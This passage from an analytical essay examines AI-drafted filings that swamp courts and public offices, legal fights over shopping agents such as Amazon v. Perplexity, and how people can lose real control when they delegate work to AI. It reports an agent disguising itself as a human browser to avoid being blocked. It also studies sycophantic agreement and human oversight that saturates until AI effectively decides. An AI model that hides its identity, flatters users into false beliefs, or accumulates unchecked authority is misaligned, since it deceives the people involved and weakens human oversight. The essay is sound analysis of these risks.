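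The debt explanation fits the data poorly. People who fall behind on payments mostly get sued, so the number of defendants without lawyers should have risen. Shah and Levy found that it fell slightly, while the number of plaintiffs without lawyers roughly doubled. The cutback in federal enforcement fits better, because it would produce more plaintiffs and the biggest jump came in 2025, but it could not explain the rise in 2024.

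In Law360 Pulse's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success*, Jason Tashea of the National Center for State Courts says self-represented filings also rose in the last big recession, by nearly 13% between 2007 and 2013. The Georgetown response puts that rise at 42% between 2008 and 2012. The 2025 figure is 79% above the earlier average, so a similar recession would explain only part of the increase.

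Courts' workload grew faster than the number of cases. Every motion, response, order and hearing adds an entry to a case's record. By the second quarter of 2025, self-represented cases were generating 158% more entries per court in their first 180 days than before ChatGPT. Cases with lawyers also produced more entries each, presumably because lawyers use AI too. Despite the extra work, cases did not take longer to finish.

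### Complaints, tribunals and information requests in Britain

Most of the British figures from autumn 2026 come from a Guardian report, which Media Drum World's *AI clog* (2026) summarises. Deborah Evans, who heads an association of council lawyers, said that a typical complaint to a council used to be about two pages long and is now around ten times that length. A caseworker for a Labour MP said that half the emails her office receives are "some form of AI". These figures are experienced people's impressions, and nobody has checked them by counting.

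Official counts, where they exist, are less dramatic or harder to interpret. Transport for London received 4,769 information requests in 2025–26, its highest total but only 5% more than the previous peak two years earlier. Individuals filed 14,000 employment tribunal claims between April and June 2026, up 28% on a year before, but the government figures don't record who used AI. The tribunals also finished fewer cases in those months, so new claims don't fully explain the 70,000 cases still open at the end of June.

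Some of the extra work comes from mistakes that a better tool might avoid. The public services ombudsman for Wales received a record 3,500 complaints in 2024–25, up 10%. According to the office's legal director, some people complain to the ombudsman before they have complained to the body concerned, and AI tools give wrong information about what the ombudsman can do (Haines, *Watchdog ‘stretched to limit’ amid deluge of complaints*).

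Large numbers can also make submissions look like more reading than they are. RadicalxChange's *building the canals before the flood* describes a go-kart track at risk of losing its lease. Its supporters used AI to send the council 3,682 submissions totalling 345,000 words, which the operator boasted would take staff 45 days to read. The submissions averaged about 94 words, and a person reading 200 words a minute would finish them all in 29 hours. Logging and answering them might take weeks, but that work would come mostly from the number of submissions rather than their length.

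### Who pays for each response

Governments had responded in 56% of the cases that Schmitz and colleagues collected, usually with small measures such as guidance on using AI. The researchers group the possible responses into four types. The last column of the table is partly a judgement, because nobody has measured who bears these costs.

| Response | Cases | Example | Who mainly pays |
|---|---|---|---|
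| Add friction | 14 | Japanese authorities blocked some consultation comments by internet address | Poorer and less confident applicants |
| Reduce what applicants can gain | No count given | Narrower eligibility, or fines for failed applications | Claimants, including those who never used AI |
| Redesign the service | 13 | South Korea introduced a way to check case numbers | Taxpayers, mostly at the start |
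| Use AI in processing | 21 | Brazil improved its detection of AI-generated medical certificates | Taxpayers, and the office if it comes to depend on one provider |

If an office does nothing about a rise in complaints, its staff work more and the public waits longer. British councils get no extra money when complaints rise. The head of one Scottish MP's office told the Guardian that her team was exhausted and working beyond its contracted hours. The Welsh ombudsman asked for a 5.4% budget increase, including 2.4 percentage points for extra demand, which would shift part of the cost to taxpayers.

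Fees are the quickest way to reduce demand. Australia's government considered bringing back charges for freedom-of-information requests because of what it described as a wave of AI-generated ones. Opposition politicians attacked the plan as undemocratic. The case is weak evidence that fees work, because Schmitz and colleagues include reintroduced Australian fees among responses that appear to have worked but elsewhere say only that the government considered them.

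A fee does at least suit the Australian problem, which they classify as one of volume, because someone who sends a hundred requests pays a hundred times. The fee would not shorten a rambling request, and a well-funded campaign could afford to pay it.

German ministers are having the same argument about a smaller fee. The presidents of the higher social courts proposed charging €15 for each urgent application, to make people consider whether they need one. Saxony and Hesse supported a fee when the state justice ministers met in Hamburg in November 2026, but others feared it would also deter people with good cases. The ministers asked a working group for proposals by February, and any fee would need a vote in the federal parliament.

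The fee would not pay for many judges. If everyone who applied in Lower Saxony in the first half of 2026 had paid it, it would have raised about €46,000. Its effect would come from deterring applications. If people weigh only the money and don't get the fee back, an application is worth making when the chance of success times the amount at stake exceeds the €15 fee. The fee would then deter anyone with less than a 5% chance in a dispute over €300 and anyone with less than a 25% chance in a dispute over €60, so it would deter small claims as well as weak ones.

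A court fee would also stop some people with strong claims from suing because they can't afford it. *Neue Gebühr für die Klage beim Sozialgericht?*, an article on a German website for benefit claimants, gives the example of Jennifer, whose job centre has cut her benefit by counting wages from a job that ended two months earlier. When it rejects her objection, she has €18 left. Jens Blüggel, president of one of the higher social courts, has suggested waiving the fee for people who apply at the court in person, but that would not help someone too ill to leave home.

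A modest fee may not limit the surge for long. Self-represented lawsuits in US federal courts rose steeply even though filing one costs $405, a fee that people with little money can ask the court to waive. The comparison is loose, because the sums at stake in lawsuits are often much larger.

**Redesign** shifts work from the applicant to the office. Social courts in Lower Saxony offer simple forms, and their staff will write down a claim for people who come in. Applicants can use such a form to state which payment is missing and what will happen before the court decides, which is more useful to a judge than eighty pages of legal argument. Neue Richtervereinigung (2026), an association of German judges, proposes something similar online, with help for those who need it. VdK, a large German welfare association, opposes fees and suggests a page limit, which some European courts already have.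 British bodies are considering word limits and templates, according to TechRadar's *Everyone's got a free lawyer*.

Some services could drop the application altogether. TNO Vector's *When AI floods government services* suggests paying a benefit automatically when the state already knows who qualifies. But this needs reliable records that offices can share, and often a change in the law, so it can take years. All 13 redesigns in the dataset were small.

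Schmitz and colleagues also recommend digital identity, an official way to prove online who one is. An office that knows who is applying can limit how many requests each person makes, spot campaigns that use false names and fill in details it already holds. This limits the number of requests but not their length, because a person with a verified identity can still send 300 pages. South Korea has a mandatory digital identity system, yet it appears in the dataset because electronic lawsuits there have become more complex. People who struggle to get or use a digital identity would need another way to apply.

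**AI in processing** is the most common of the three responses the researchers counted. Developers in the German state of Baden-Württemberg are building an assistant that organises and summarises long submissions, and some social courts will try it from 2027. A human judge must still decide each case. Germany's state justice ministers supported this kind of use in *KI-Einsatz im Zivilprozess effektiv gestalten* (Justizministerkonferenz, 2026).

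Unlike a fee, a tool that summarizes incoming documents keeps no one out. But a summary may omit the one sentence that matters. Language models also prefer text written by other models, and if this carries over to court papers, it would count against people who write their own. An office that can no longer get through its post without the software also has less choice when the provider raises its price or changes the model. Volunteers who review software contributions have started using similar tools because they, too, struggle to keep up with the volume.

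Schmitz and colleagues think these measures will be enough to prevent most services from breaking down, but they worry that governments will wait until a surge arrives and then charge fees or close websites, because nothing else works fast enough. *Local Government Lawyer* described their work in more alarming terms, saying that authorities will soon run out of capacity unless they act quickly.

### Need that friction had hidden

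Many of the new requests come from people who are entitled to make them. Applying used to take effort, which may have kept out people with good claims as well as people with bad ones. If so, part of the surge reflects unmet need that already existed but that the offices never saw.

The German figures partly support this. The annual number of new social court cases fell by 182,099 between 2010 and 2024, according to VdK (2026), which partly blames court closures and a loss of trust. The recent increases therefore started from a low point. Legal help is also scarce. A parliamentary question to the German federal government mentions only 1,619 specialist lawyers in social law, compared with 11,314 in employment law.

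Some claimants are plainly right. In 2025, public authorities in Saxony conceded 1,403 social court cases without a ruling and settled another 576, according to the Sächsisches Landessozialgericht, the state's higher social court. Claimants withdrew 5,643. These totals cover all claimants, whether or not they used AI. Hesse's justice minister described the success rate of AI-written urgent applications as "extremely low" but gave no figure.

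The American results are a better test of whether the extra lawsuits were mostly worthless. If they were, a growing share should fail. Shah and Levy looked at cases that ended within 180 days and found that judges dismissed 63% of them after ChatGPT's release, compared with about 60% before. The share that settled rose from about 20% to 23%. Because there were also many more cases, the number of settlements rose from roughly 390 a quarter to more than 900. Outright wins remained below 1%, and some settlements may have been small payments to get rid of nuisance suits, but hundreds more people each quarter seem to have got something.

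In Cohen-Sasson's data, judges dismissed 61.1% of complaints that showed signs of AI drafting and 53.6% of the others. He argues that AI removes two filters: the effort of writing a complaint and the lawyer who would have advised against it. But people with weak cases may be more likely to use AI because lawyers turn them down, so the comparison cannot show whether the same person would have done better without AI.

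Results in individual cases have been mixed. Nan Zhong approached about 80 lawyers and legal organisations before suing four universities that had rejected his son. None would take the cases, so he and his son wrote the complaints with AI, and one complaint has partly survived a motion to dismiss. A defence lawyer in Ohio told Law360 Pulse about a woman with what he considered a viable case who filed five or six very long complaints, apparently with AI. The court threw out the whole case. He thought a lawyer would have recovered something for her.

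The effect on public finances depends on which kind of request is growing. Reading a hopeless 80-page application takes a judge's time and helps nobody. Paying a benefit to someone who was already entitled to it also costs taxpayers money, but lawmakers accepted that cost when they created the entitlement. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions bases its benefit budgets on how many people have claimed in the past. If agents help more eligible people to claim, the department will need either a larger budget or lower benefits, which would also hurt existing claimants.

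## Who decides whether an agent may use a website, and who pays for its visits?

Unlike a benefits office, a shop can usually turn visitors away from its website, but it is less clear whether the shop may turn away an agent sent by one of its customers. Amazon and Perplexity, a start-up that makes an AI web browser, have been fighting over this in American courts since November 2025. An agent's visit also costs the site money, because it uses the site's servers but nobody sees the advertisements that help pay for them.

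### How websites dealt with automated visitors

Until recently, most automated visitors were simple programs, such as the crawlers that search engines use to index pages and the scrapers that copy prices or text in bulk. A site owner can ask these programs to avoid parts of the site by listing those parts in a file called robots.txt, but nothing enforces the request. According to Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026) in *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*, most scrapers respect these files anyway, although some early AI systems, such as PerplexityBot, ignored them.

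Owners can also look for signs that a visitor is a program. Sites check the user-agent string, a short label that every browser sends to identify itself. They also check the reputation of the visitor's internet address and the speed of the requests, since a program can open pages faster than a person can. Many sites also ban automated access in their terms of service, the contract users accept when they open an account.

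American courts have drawn a rough distinction between public pages and pages behind a login. In *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn*, copying pages that anyone could see did not count as unauthorized access under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking, though LinkedIn could still enforce the ban on copying in its terms. Private accounts had more protection. In 2016 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled against Power Ventures, a company that gathered people's contacts from several social networks on one page. Under that ruling, a platform could withdraw such a company's access even if users had willingly shared their passwords, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026). A company that kept accessing the platform after a cease-and-desist letter broke the CFAA.

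These rules don't fit an agent working for a logged-in customer well. The customer is entitled to use the site, and the agent works through her account, often in her own browser, doing things she could do by hand. It is automated but doesn't copy the site in bulk. The site may be unable to tell the agent's visit from hers, and Pattison and colleagues say that many sites respond by treating all automated traffic as malicious. Developers then look for ways around each new defence.

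### Amazon v. Perplexity

Perplexity's browser, Comet, has an optional assistant that can shop for its user. If asked to find a kettle on Amazon, the assistant takes screenshots of the page on the user's computer and sends them to Perplexity's servers. The servers send back instructions for navigating the site, which the browser follows on the user's computer. PPC Land's *Why Amazon's 69 billion ad business hangs on a browser lawsuit* reports that Amazon's own expert conceded that Perplexity made no direct requests to Amazon.

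Amazon told Perplexity's chief executive before Comet's release, and the company again afterwards, that Perplexity's AI products could not use Amazon's store. It sued on 4 November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) and a similar Californian law (Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Sues to Stop Perplexity From Using AI Tool to Buy Stuff*, 2025). The complaint alleged that Comet sent the same user-agent string as Google's Chrome browser, which made the assistant look like a human shopper (PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*). Perplexity replied that Amazon really objected to agents because they "don't have eyeballs" for its advertising (The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity's AI shopping tools*).

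On 9 March 2026 District Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction, a ban that would apply while the case continued, though she had earlier indicated that it was a close call. In her view, Perplexity needed Amazon's permission as well as the customer's. She relied on the Power Ventures ruling, and Perplexity objected that this would let any platform shut out agents regardless of what its users wanted, according to PYMNTS's *Perplexity Asks Federal Court to Lift Amazon Shopping Agent Ban*. Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reported that the ban never took effect because the Ninth Circuit paused it about a week later.

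On 4 August, three judges lifted the injunction in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (Smith, 2026). The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorization. Judge Smith wrote that "whoever" means a person or a company, so the assistant, which is a tool, cannot itself break the law. The Supreme Court has defined access as entering a computer system, so the judges also had to decide whether Perplexity had used its tool to enter Amazon's computers. They thought it had not, because Perplexity received screenshots and sent instructions, but the user was the one who entered.

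The judges gave two further reasons for reading the CFAA narrowly. It is mainly a criminal statute, so courts resolve its ambiguities against liability. Amazon's reading could also have made ordinary customers criminally liable for helping Perplexity get in. The judges did not have to decide whose permission counts, because they found that Perplexity had probably not accessed anything.

Amazon's best reply was that Perplexity's servers, not the customer, choose each step after she makes her request. The judges accepted that the assistant does more than passively collect data, but they gave more weight to the route the data takes. That route has little to do with Amazon's worries about security and advertising, and relying on it could produce odd results. If an agent that can run in the cloud, such as Gemini Spark, contacts a shop directly from its provider's computers, a court might find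 that the provider has accessed the site, even though the customer made the same request. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* warns developers that agents carry more risk when their traffic doesn't pass through the user's computer.

The judges assessed Amazon's chances of winning on the evidence so far and did not give a final verdict. They left open whether Perplexity might be liable under other areas of law, or if it had more control over the assistant. They added in a footnote that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service.

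Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, as Konnath (2026) reported in *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. On 10 September the court left the decision in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Amazon then filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals court.

Perplexity asked the district court to dismiss the new complaint. At a hearing on 20 November, the judge indicated that at least one claim, about tinkering by Perplexity's own employees, might be viable (Eslinger, 2026, *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*). The judge has since cut parts of the suit but allowed the claims about iPhones and iPads to proceed (Eslinger, 2026, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*, reported 1 December). If the assistant reaches Amazon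 by a different route on those devices, the August reasoning may not protect Perplexity there.

### Blocking agents through the customer's contract

Amazon blocked Muse, Meta's personal agent, without waiting for the courts. The block began on 20 September, after Meta declined Amazon's request to remove Amazon from the app. Constantin (2026) reported in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* that shoppers saw a pop-up saying an unauthorized agent violated the conditions of use "to which our customers have agreed".

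Those words point to the customer's contract rather than to hacking law. Meta and Perplexity may never have agreed to Amazon's conditions of use, but their users have. After August, a shop that wants to keep agents out has more reason to rely on technical blocks and on its power over its customers. Pattison and colleagues report that the head of product at X, the social network, has already threatened to ban users who experiment with automated access.

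Amazon said it blocked Muse because the agent did not identify itself, appeared to store customers' login details, and showed people products without regard to their shopping history. Meta had said at launch that Muse cannot see passwords or payment methods, because it uses them from secure storage. Amazon also argued that apps which buy from other businesses should respect those businesses' decisions about taking part. It compared Muse to a food delivery app, which needs a restaurant's agreement, according to The Business Times' *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI agent from its retail site* (2026).

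Much of the dispute is about whether that comparison is right. A delivery app presents itself to the public as a place to order a restaurant's food, and the restaurant has an interest in how it does so. A browser opens the sites its user chooses, and no shop expects to approve each browser. Muse is like a browser in that it acts on one person's instructions, but like a delivery app in that it puts Meta between that person and the shop, and Meta has made deals with some shops and not others.

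Amazon has its own assistant to protect. Its chief executive, Andy Jassy, told analysts that more than 400 million customers had used Alexa for shopping in the past year, and that American customers who shop with it spend 50% more per order, according to Mint's *Amazon wants shoppers to use Alexa, not Meta's Muse*. Keen shoppers may be more likely to use Alexa, so the second figure does not show that the assistant makes people spend more. But the figure helps to explain why Amazon would rather customers used Alexa than Meta's assistant.

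Blocking agents has probably cost Amazon few sales so far. The Business Times reported in September that people mostly used agents to research products rather than buy them. That may be changing. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in October that more than a quarter of the 10 million people who had set up Muse had used it for shopping, and that their average purchase was over $200. Meta's figures don't include how many of those people bought anything.

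### Three principles for access

Pattison and colleagues published their paper in July, three weeks before the Ninth Circuit's decision. They argue from the consumer's side and propose three principles.

**Delegation** means that a person who is entitled to use a service should normally be able to use it through an agent. The agent has no right of its own and may do only what its user could do. A platform may forbid someone to share an account with a friend, but Pattison and colleagues argue that using an agent is different, because the friend might otherwise have paid for the service, whereas an AI agent would never have been a customer.

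The company behind the agent also benefits. It may charge a subscription, learn what people buy, or favour shops that have signed deals with it. Pattison and colleagues would count some of this, such as collecting training data for the provider, as a breach of the agent's duty to its user. They would not, and presumably could not, rule out ordinary profit.

**Transparency** would require platforms to disclose which agents they block and why, and agents to identify themselves. If the user could have visited anonymously, the agent would only need to show that someone had authorized it.

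At present, an agent that identifies itself may be easier to block. Perplexity chose not to use a user-agent string that would have let Amazon block its assistant. Developers are therefore unlikely to identify their agents unless sites must give a good reason for blocking them, so transparency depends on the other two principles.

Under **proportional restriction**, a site may limit agents only to deal with a concrete risk. The limit must reduce that risk, no milder measure may work equally well, and the limit must not do more harm than good. If agents overload a shop's servers, for example, the shop could cap their requests per minute instead of banning them. A support group could ask to remain a place for humans. Preventing fraud and protecting other people's privacy would also be good reasons, but protecting a platform's own agent from competition would not.

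Lost advertising is the hardest case. An agent may fetch a page's text without loading the advertisements, and even if it loads them, no person sees them. Pattison and colleagues think this loss may not justify banning agents, because the law already lets people use ad blockers. They add that large platforms have been accused of taking publishers' readers by showing their content elsewhere. The second point is a fair answer to those platforms but not to a local newspaper. The comparison with ad blockers is also limited, because a site can survive if some visitors skip the advertisements but perhaps not if most do. Pattison and colleagues acknowledge that they have no full plan for funding the web.

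They had described the courts as moving towards a rule that an agent needs permission from both the user and the platform. The Ninth Circuit's August decision stopped that movement under hacking law, at least for agents that work through the user's own computer. But the judges did not adopt the delegation principle, and a platform still has no general duty to admit an agent, to say that it is blocking one, or to try a milder measure first.

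### How the power to exclude affects investment

*Delegation Rights* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) uses an economic model to examine how a platform's power to refuse any agent affects people's willingness to build useful ones. It defines a delegation right as an account holder's authority to let an automated proxy use privileges she already has. She can withdraw that authority at any time, and the agent acts in her name without becoming an owner of the account.

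In the model, a user, an agent company and a platform each invest before they bargain over the gains. The user spends time setting up tasks, explaining her preferences and checking the results. The agent company adapts its software to the platform and builds in safeguards. The platform pays for reliable servers, identity checks and fraud prevention. They cannot fix the terms by contract in advance, and much of their investment is of little use elsewhere.

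For example, an agent company could spend £50,000 adapting its agent to one shop's website, which would create £120,000 of benefits for the user, the company and the shop to share. Zhang and Xu assume that the parties divide the gains by the Shapley value, which gives each party the average amount it adds by joining the deal, across every order in which the parties could join.

If the shop controls access, the three parties produce nothing until all of them have joined, so whoever joins last adds the whole £120,000. Each party is last in a third of the possible orders and therefore gets £40,000. But the company would have to spend £50,000 building the agent first, so it would lose £10,000. It foresees this loss and doesn't build the agent. Economists call this the hold-up problem, because the shop can use its power to refuse access after the company has spent its money.

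Now suppose the user has a protected right to send the agent, and that she and the company could get £90,000 of the benefits without the shop's cooperation. The shop adds £30,000 if it joins last and nothing otherwise, so its share falls to £10,000. The user and the company get £55,000 each. The company makes a profit of £5,000, so it builds the agent.

The agent might also harm people outside the bargain, for instance by exposing other customers' data. If this harm came to £30,000 and a £4,000 safeguard would prevent it, the company would still have no financial reason to buy the safeguard, because it bears none of the harm. To solve this, Zhang and Xu propose certified delegation, in which the platform must admit an agent that meets a verified standard but can refuse any other.

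| Who controls access | Company's profit | Harm to others | Total gain after costs and harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| The platform | None, as it doesn't build the agent | None | £0 |
| The user | £5,000 | £30,000 | £40,000 |
| The user, if the agent has a certificate | £1,000 | None | £66,000 |

Certification does best here partly because it is free. If the certificate itself cost more than £1,000, the company would stay out and the gain would disappear. A large provider could spread the cost over many more users, so an expensive standard would favour it over small rivals.

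The case against platform control also holds only if the shop and the company cannot agree on terms first. If they could sign a contract before the work began, they could share the £70,000 that remains after costs, and the company would build the agent even though the shop controlled access. Meta has made such arrangements with Shopify, Walmart and Best Buy, according to Mint. A start-up may find it harder to open negotiations, so the hold-up problem is probably worse for small agent companies than for Meta.

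A platform also has less leverage over an agent that required little investment specific to that platform, such as one that can use almost any website as a person would. Platforms invest too, and a platform whose share falls from £40,000 to £10,000 has less reason to pay for fraud checks that benefit everyone.

Zhang and Xu accept that no arrangement is best everywhere. User control does better where most of the value comes from the agent and the user's own effort, and platform control where the main concern is identity or other people's private information. Certification beat both in their simulations, but they chose the parameter values for illustration and did not estimate them from any real dispute.

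### What the visits cost, and who can adapt

Platforms told Pattison and colleagues that an agent answering one person's question can generate twenty times as much traffic as a human visitor. That figure is plausible for an agent that opens twenty pages to compare kettles, but the platforms have an interest in the answer. Wikipedia and other sites have also reported large increases in automated traffic. Most of that traffic still comes from scrapers collecting training data for AI models, so a site that blocked only its customers' agents would not save much.

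Courts have sometimes let sites use the old law of trespass against costs like these. In 2000 a judge ordered an auction-comparison company to stop crawling eBay with a program that accounted for about 1.5% of the site's daily traffic. Three years later, in a case about mass emails to Intel's employees, California's highest court required evidence of damage to the company's computers. A shop would have trouble showing that one customer's agent had damaged its computers.

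Amazon is probably less concerned about its servers than about losing advertising revenue. To sue under the CFAA, it had to show losses of at least $5,000, and the district judge found that it had spent significantly more than that, including many hours of staff time on tools to detect and block Comet. Its advertising revenue in 2025 was roughly $68.6 billion, according to PYMNTS, so a 1% loss would be about $686 million. Jassy said in October that outside agents were not to blame for a disappointing quarter in advertising, so the concern is still about future losses.

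Blocking agents is much cheaper than rebuilding a site to serve them. Cloudflare, a company that protects websites, offers a free tool called Turnstile that screens out automated visitors. If the jam maker sells from her own website, she could install Turnstile, but she could hardly pay for a separate ordering system for agents and someone to maintain it. Walmart and Best Buy can negotiate with Meta directly. Shopify runs online shops for many smaller sellers, and its deal with Meta may spare those sellers some of the work, but it also makes them dependent on the terms Shopify negotiated.

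A small site owner who installs a blocker to stop scrapers may also turn away her customers' agents. She might never find out how many sales she lost, since the agents can buy from a competitor instead.

### Charging for automated visits

Sites could also let agents in and charge them. Some publishers already sell licences to AI companies. At first these licences mostly paid for training data, but Pattison and colleagues say publishers increasingly want to sell up-to-date articles that a chatbot can look up while answering a question. Each publisher negotiates directly with an AI company, which suits well-known newspapers better than small ones.

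Smaller publishers can use schemes that license many sites at once, such as those of TollBit, RedPine and RSL. Others charge automated visitors for each page they fetch (pay-per-crawl). Pattison and colleagues also expect agents to make very small payments on their users' behalf. People tend to dislike deciding whether to pay 2p for an article, because the decision takes more effort than the money is worth. An agent could decide for them within a budget.

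Small payments from agents might replace publishers' lost advertising income overall but still leave some publishers much worse off. Suppose a reader used to look at two pages on one newspaper's site, each of which earned 1p from advertisements. Her agent now reads one page on each of twenty sites, including the newspaper's, and pays 0.1p a page. Publishers as a group still receive 2p, but the newspaper gets only 0.1p, or 95% less. The other nineteen sites get 0.1p each, even if their articles were of no use to the agent.

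The agent's provider would probably pay the websites and then recover the money through subscriptions or commissions from shops. A provider that also runs a search engine or a shop could absorb the cost more easily than a start-up. Agents that are free to use might avoid sites that charge, leaving their users with only free information.

None of these schemes works unless sites can keep out visitors who don't pay. Reddit, the discussion site, is suing Oxylabs, a Lithuanian company it accuses of scraping its data for Perplexity. A New York judge has largely refused to dismiss the claims against Oxylabs, and did not accept that the company's legitimate services or location excused it, according to Koenig (2026) in *Legit Purpose, Int'l Home Can't Stop Reddit Scraping Claims*. That case concerns bulk copying rather than an agent visiting a site for a customer. To charge bulk copiers and customers'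 agents differently, a site has to tell them apart, so a customer's agent would have to identify itself. The site could then use that information to block the agent, unless the law limits its power to refuse.

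## Can people lose control without anyone taking it?

Suppose the mixer firm's purchasing manager worries that she has given the agent too much control, and decides to approve every order herself. Each morning the agent sends her a list with a supplier, a price and two sentences of reasons for each order. She can refuse any order, but she has other work to do and the reasons look sensible, and after six months she has refused none.

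In 1997 the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole distinguished formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. Real authority tends to go to whoever has the information. In their model, a boss who hasn't studied the options often does best to approve what a better-informed subordinate suggests, provided the two want roughly the same things. So the manager can keep formal authority and lose real authority without being careless.

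Suppose she has time to look properly into ten orders a month. When the firm places twenty, she really decides half of them. Once the agent also buys screws, labels and motors, the firm places 200 orders a month and she can still look into only ten. The agent now in effect decides 95% of them, although nobody has changed her job description. Even for the ten she looks into, she mostly compares suppliers the agent picked.

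Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, applies the same idea to AI systems that advise managers. A system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can gain real authority even if managers still approve the final decision. The provider has some of that authority because it sets limits on the model's advice during training. A firm can rewrite its instructions and its staff can reword their questions, but these changes can't loosen those limits.

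Park tested this by giving models 20 business decisions with two options each, then changing the circumstances to see whether their recommendations changed. The models were OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude, and two versions of Meta's Llama, one from before and one from after alignment training, which steers a model towards values such as safety and honesty. Llama changed its recommendations much less readily after that training, and the commercial models were at least about as rigid. On Park's measure, it takes about three times as large a shift to reverse a model that picks one option 99% of the time as one that picks it 90% of the time.

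Rigid advice can be useful, because a model that changes its advice easily may do so for bad reasons. Park accepts that the same limits help prevent harmful recommendations. The decisions were hypothetical, so the test cannot show how often real managers follow a recommendation they would otherwise have rejected.

An AI system that can only give advice can still gain authority. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) argues that such a system becomes more influential as its user stops second-guessing it. A safety check before launch might find that no single answer could do much harm, because users question what they read. That finding becomes less reliable if months of good answers lead users to stop questioning them.

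### Why delegated work is hard to take back

The manager could still hand purchasing back to people. But competition rewards firms that delegate to AI agents, and staff lose skills they no longer use, so delegation is harder to reverse than to start.

In the original example, the agent makes the firm £190 a month better off. While both buyers still work there, the manager should take the job back as soon as the agent's mistakes cost more than £190 a month. Suppose the buyers have left two years later, and recruiting and training a replacement would cost £6,000. Spread over the next two years, that is £250 a month, so taking the job back is now worthwhile only if the agent's mistakes cost more than £440 a month.

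It is uncertain how hard competition pushes firms to delegate. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) expect companies that keep strict human oversight to fall behind those that give it up, possibly until they can no longer compete. A rival that kept its human buyers would be £190 a month worse off than the mixer firm, and might hardly notice the difference. Most executives in the survey by Yotzov and colleagues had seen no effect from AI on jobs or productivity, so most companies have probably not yet lost much business as a result of a competitor delegating more.

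Skills can start to disappear before an agent is able to replace them, because firms and workers stop investing in abilities that they expect machines to take over. Kulveit and colleagues call this anticipatory disinvestment. The mixer firm, for example, might decide not to train a successor to a buyer who is about to retire. It would then lack trained buyers, which would give it a reason to use the agent even if the agent turned out to be worse than expected.

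There is some evidence from medicine that people lose skills when they use AI. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors spot growths in the bowel. They compared examinations that doctors did without AI before and after its introduction. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of these patients before the AI arrived and 22.4% afterwards. The researchers did not assign doctors to use AI at random, so changes in patients or workload between the two periods may explain part of the fall.

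Human approval may also fail because there is too much to approve. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for Australia's industry department, warns of "oversight that saturates faster than humans can intervene", but does not measure how often this happens. The purchasing manager with 200 orders to approve and time to review ten is already in this position, even if all her agent's choices so far have been good.

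Sahoo's model in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (2026) assumes that an institution which delegates every decision loses 8% of its human decision-making capacity each year. After ten years, 0.92¹⁰, or about 43%, would be left. If the institution delegated only half its decisions, it would keep about 66%. The model adds 9 percentage points to the annual loss when the remaining capacity goes unused, and full delegation would then leave about 16% after ten years.

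These figures are only an illustration, because several of the sources that Sahoo cites seem not to support the 8%:

- Sahoo cites an experiment as showing that people's ability to correct an AI system fell by 10–15% a month, then uses 10–15% as a yearly rate. Over twelve months, a monthly loss of that size would compound to 72–86%.
- For a loss of about 8% a year after the privatisation of British prisons, Sahoo cites a book from 1989. Britain's first privately run prison opened in 1992.
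- For losses when an organisation's staff change roles, Sahoo cites a paper by Leggett that Kulveit and colleagues describe as being about corporate capitalism.

The 9% figure has a similar problem. Sahoo supports it partly with the paper *No temporal decay in verbal short-term memory*, which is unlikely to show how fast professional skills fade.

The model also leaves out retraining, so an institution's capacity can stay level or fall but never recover. Sahoo concludes that ordinary safeguards delay the loss without preventing it, and reports that this holds at faster and slower rates of loss. But if capacity can't recover, any steady loss will eventually take it below any threshold. A firm that sometimes had its staff place orders by hand could behave quite differently.

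### Deference in 1.5 million conversations

There is more evidence about individuals deferring to AI than about organisations doing so. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. Two of the four authors worked at Anthropic, Claude's provider, and the other two had helped write *Gradual Disempowerment*.

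The researchers define people as disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values. A transcript rarely shows what someone values, so the researchers mostly measured whether a conversation could disempower the user. They also looked for signs that it had done so, such as a user regretting a message Claude had written.

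| What the AI may distort | What counts as severe | Most common form | Conversations with signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | It confirms a delusion or invents information | Flattering agreement with the user | 0.048% |
| Value judgements | The user systematically leaves moral judgements to it | Verdicts on someone's character | None found |
| Actions | The user hands over many decisions in several areas of life | Complete scripts, such as messages to a partner | 0.018% |

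Severe potential was rare. For beliefs it appeared in 0.076% of conversations, and the other two kinds were rarer still. Sharma and colleagues point out that even this rate would mean 76,000 conversations a day for a chatbot that has 100 million. The rate for moderate and severe cases together was about 8% in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, about 5% in those about health, and below 1% in those about software development, which made up around 40% of all the conversations.

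Claude models rated the conversations after an automatic filter had removed those that seemed irrelevant. More than 95% of the ratings fell within one level of a human's rating. This is a lenient test because there were only four levels, from "none" to "severe". If a person rated a conversation as moderate, a model's rating of mild, moderate or severe would fall within one level. The filter also wrongly removed about a tenth of the conversations with moderate or severe signs. The exact percentages are therefore less reliable than the differences between topics.

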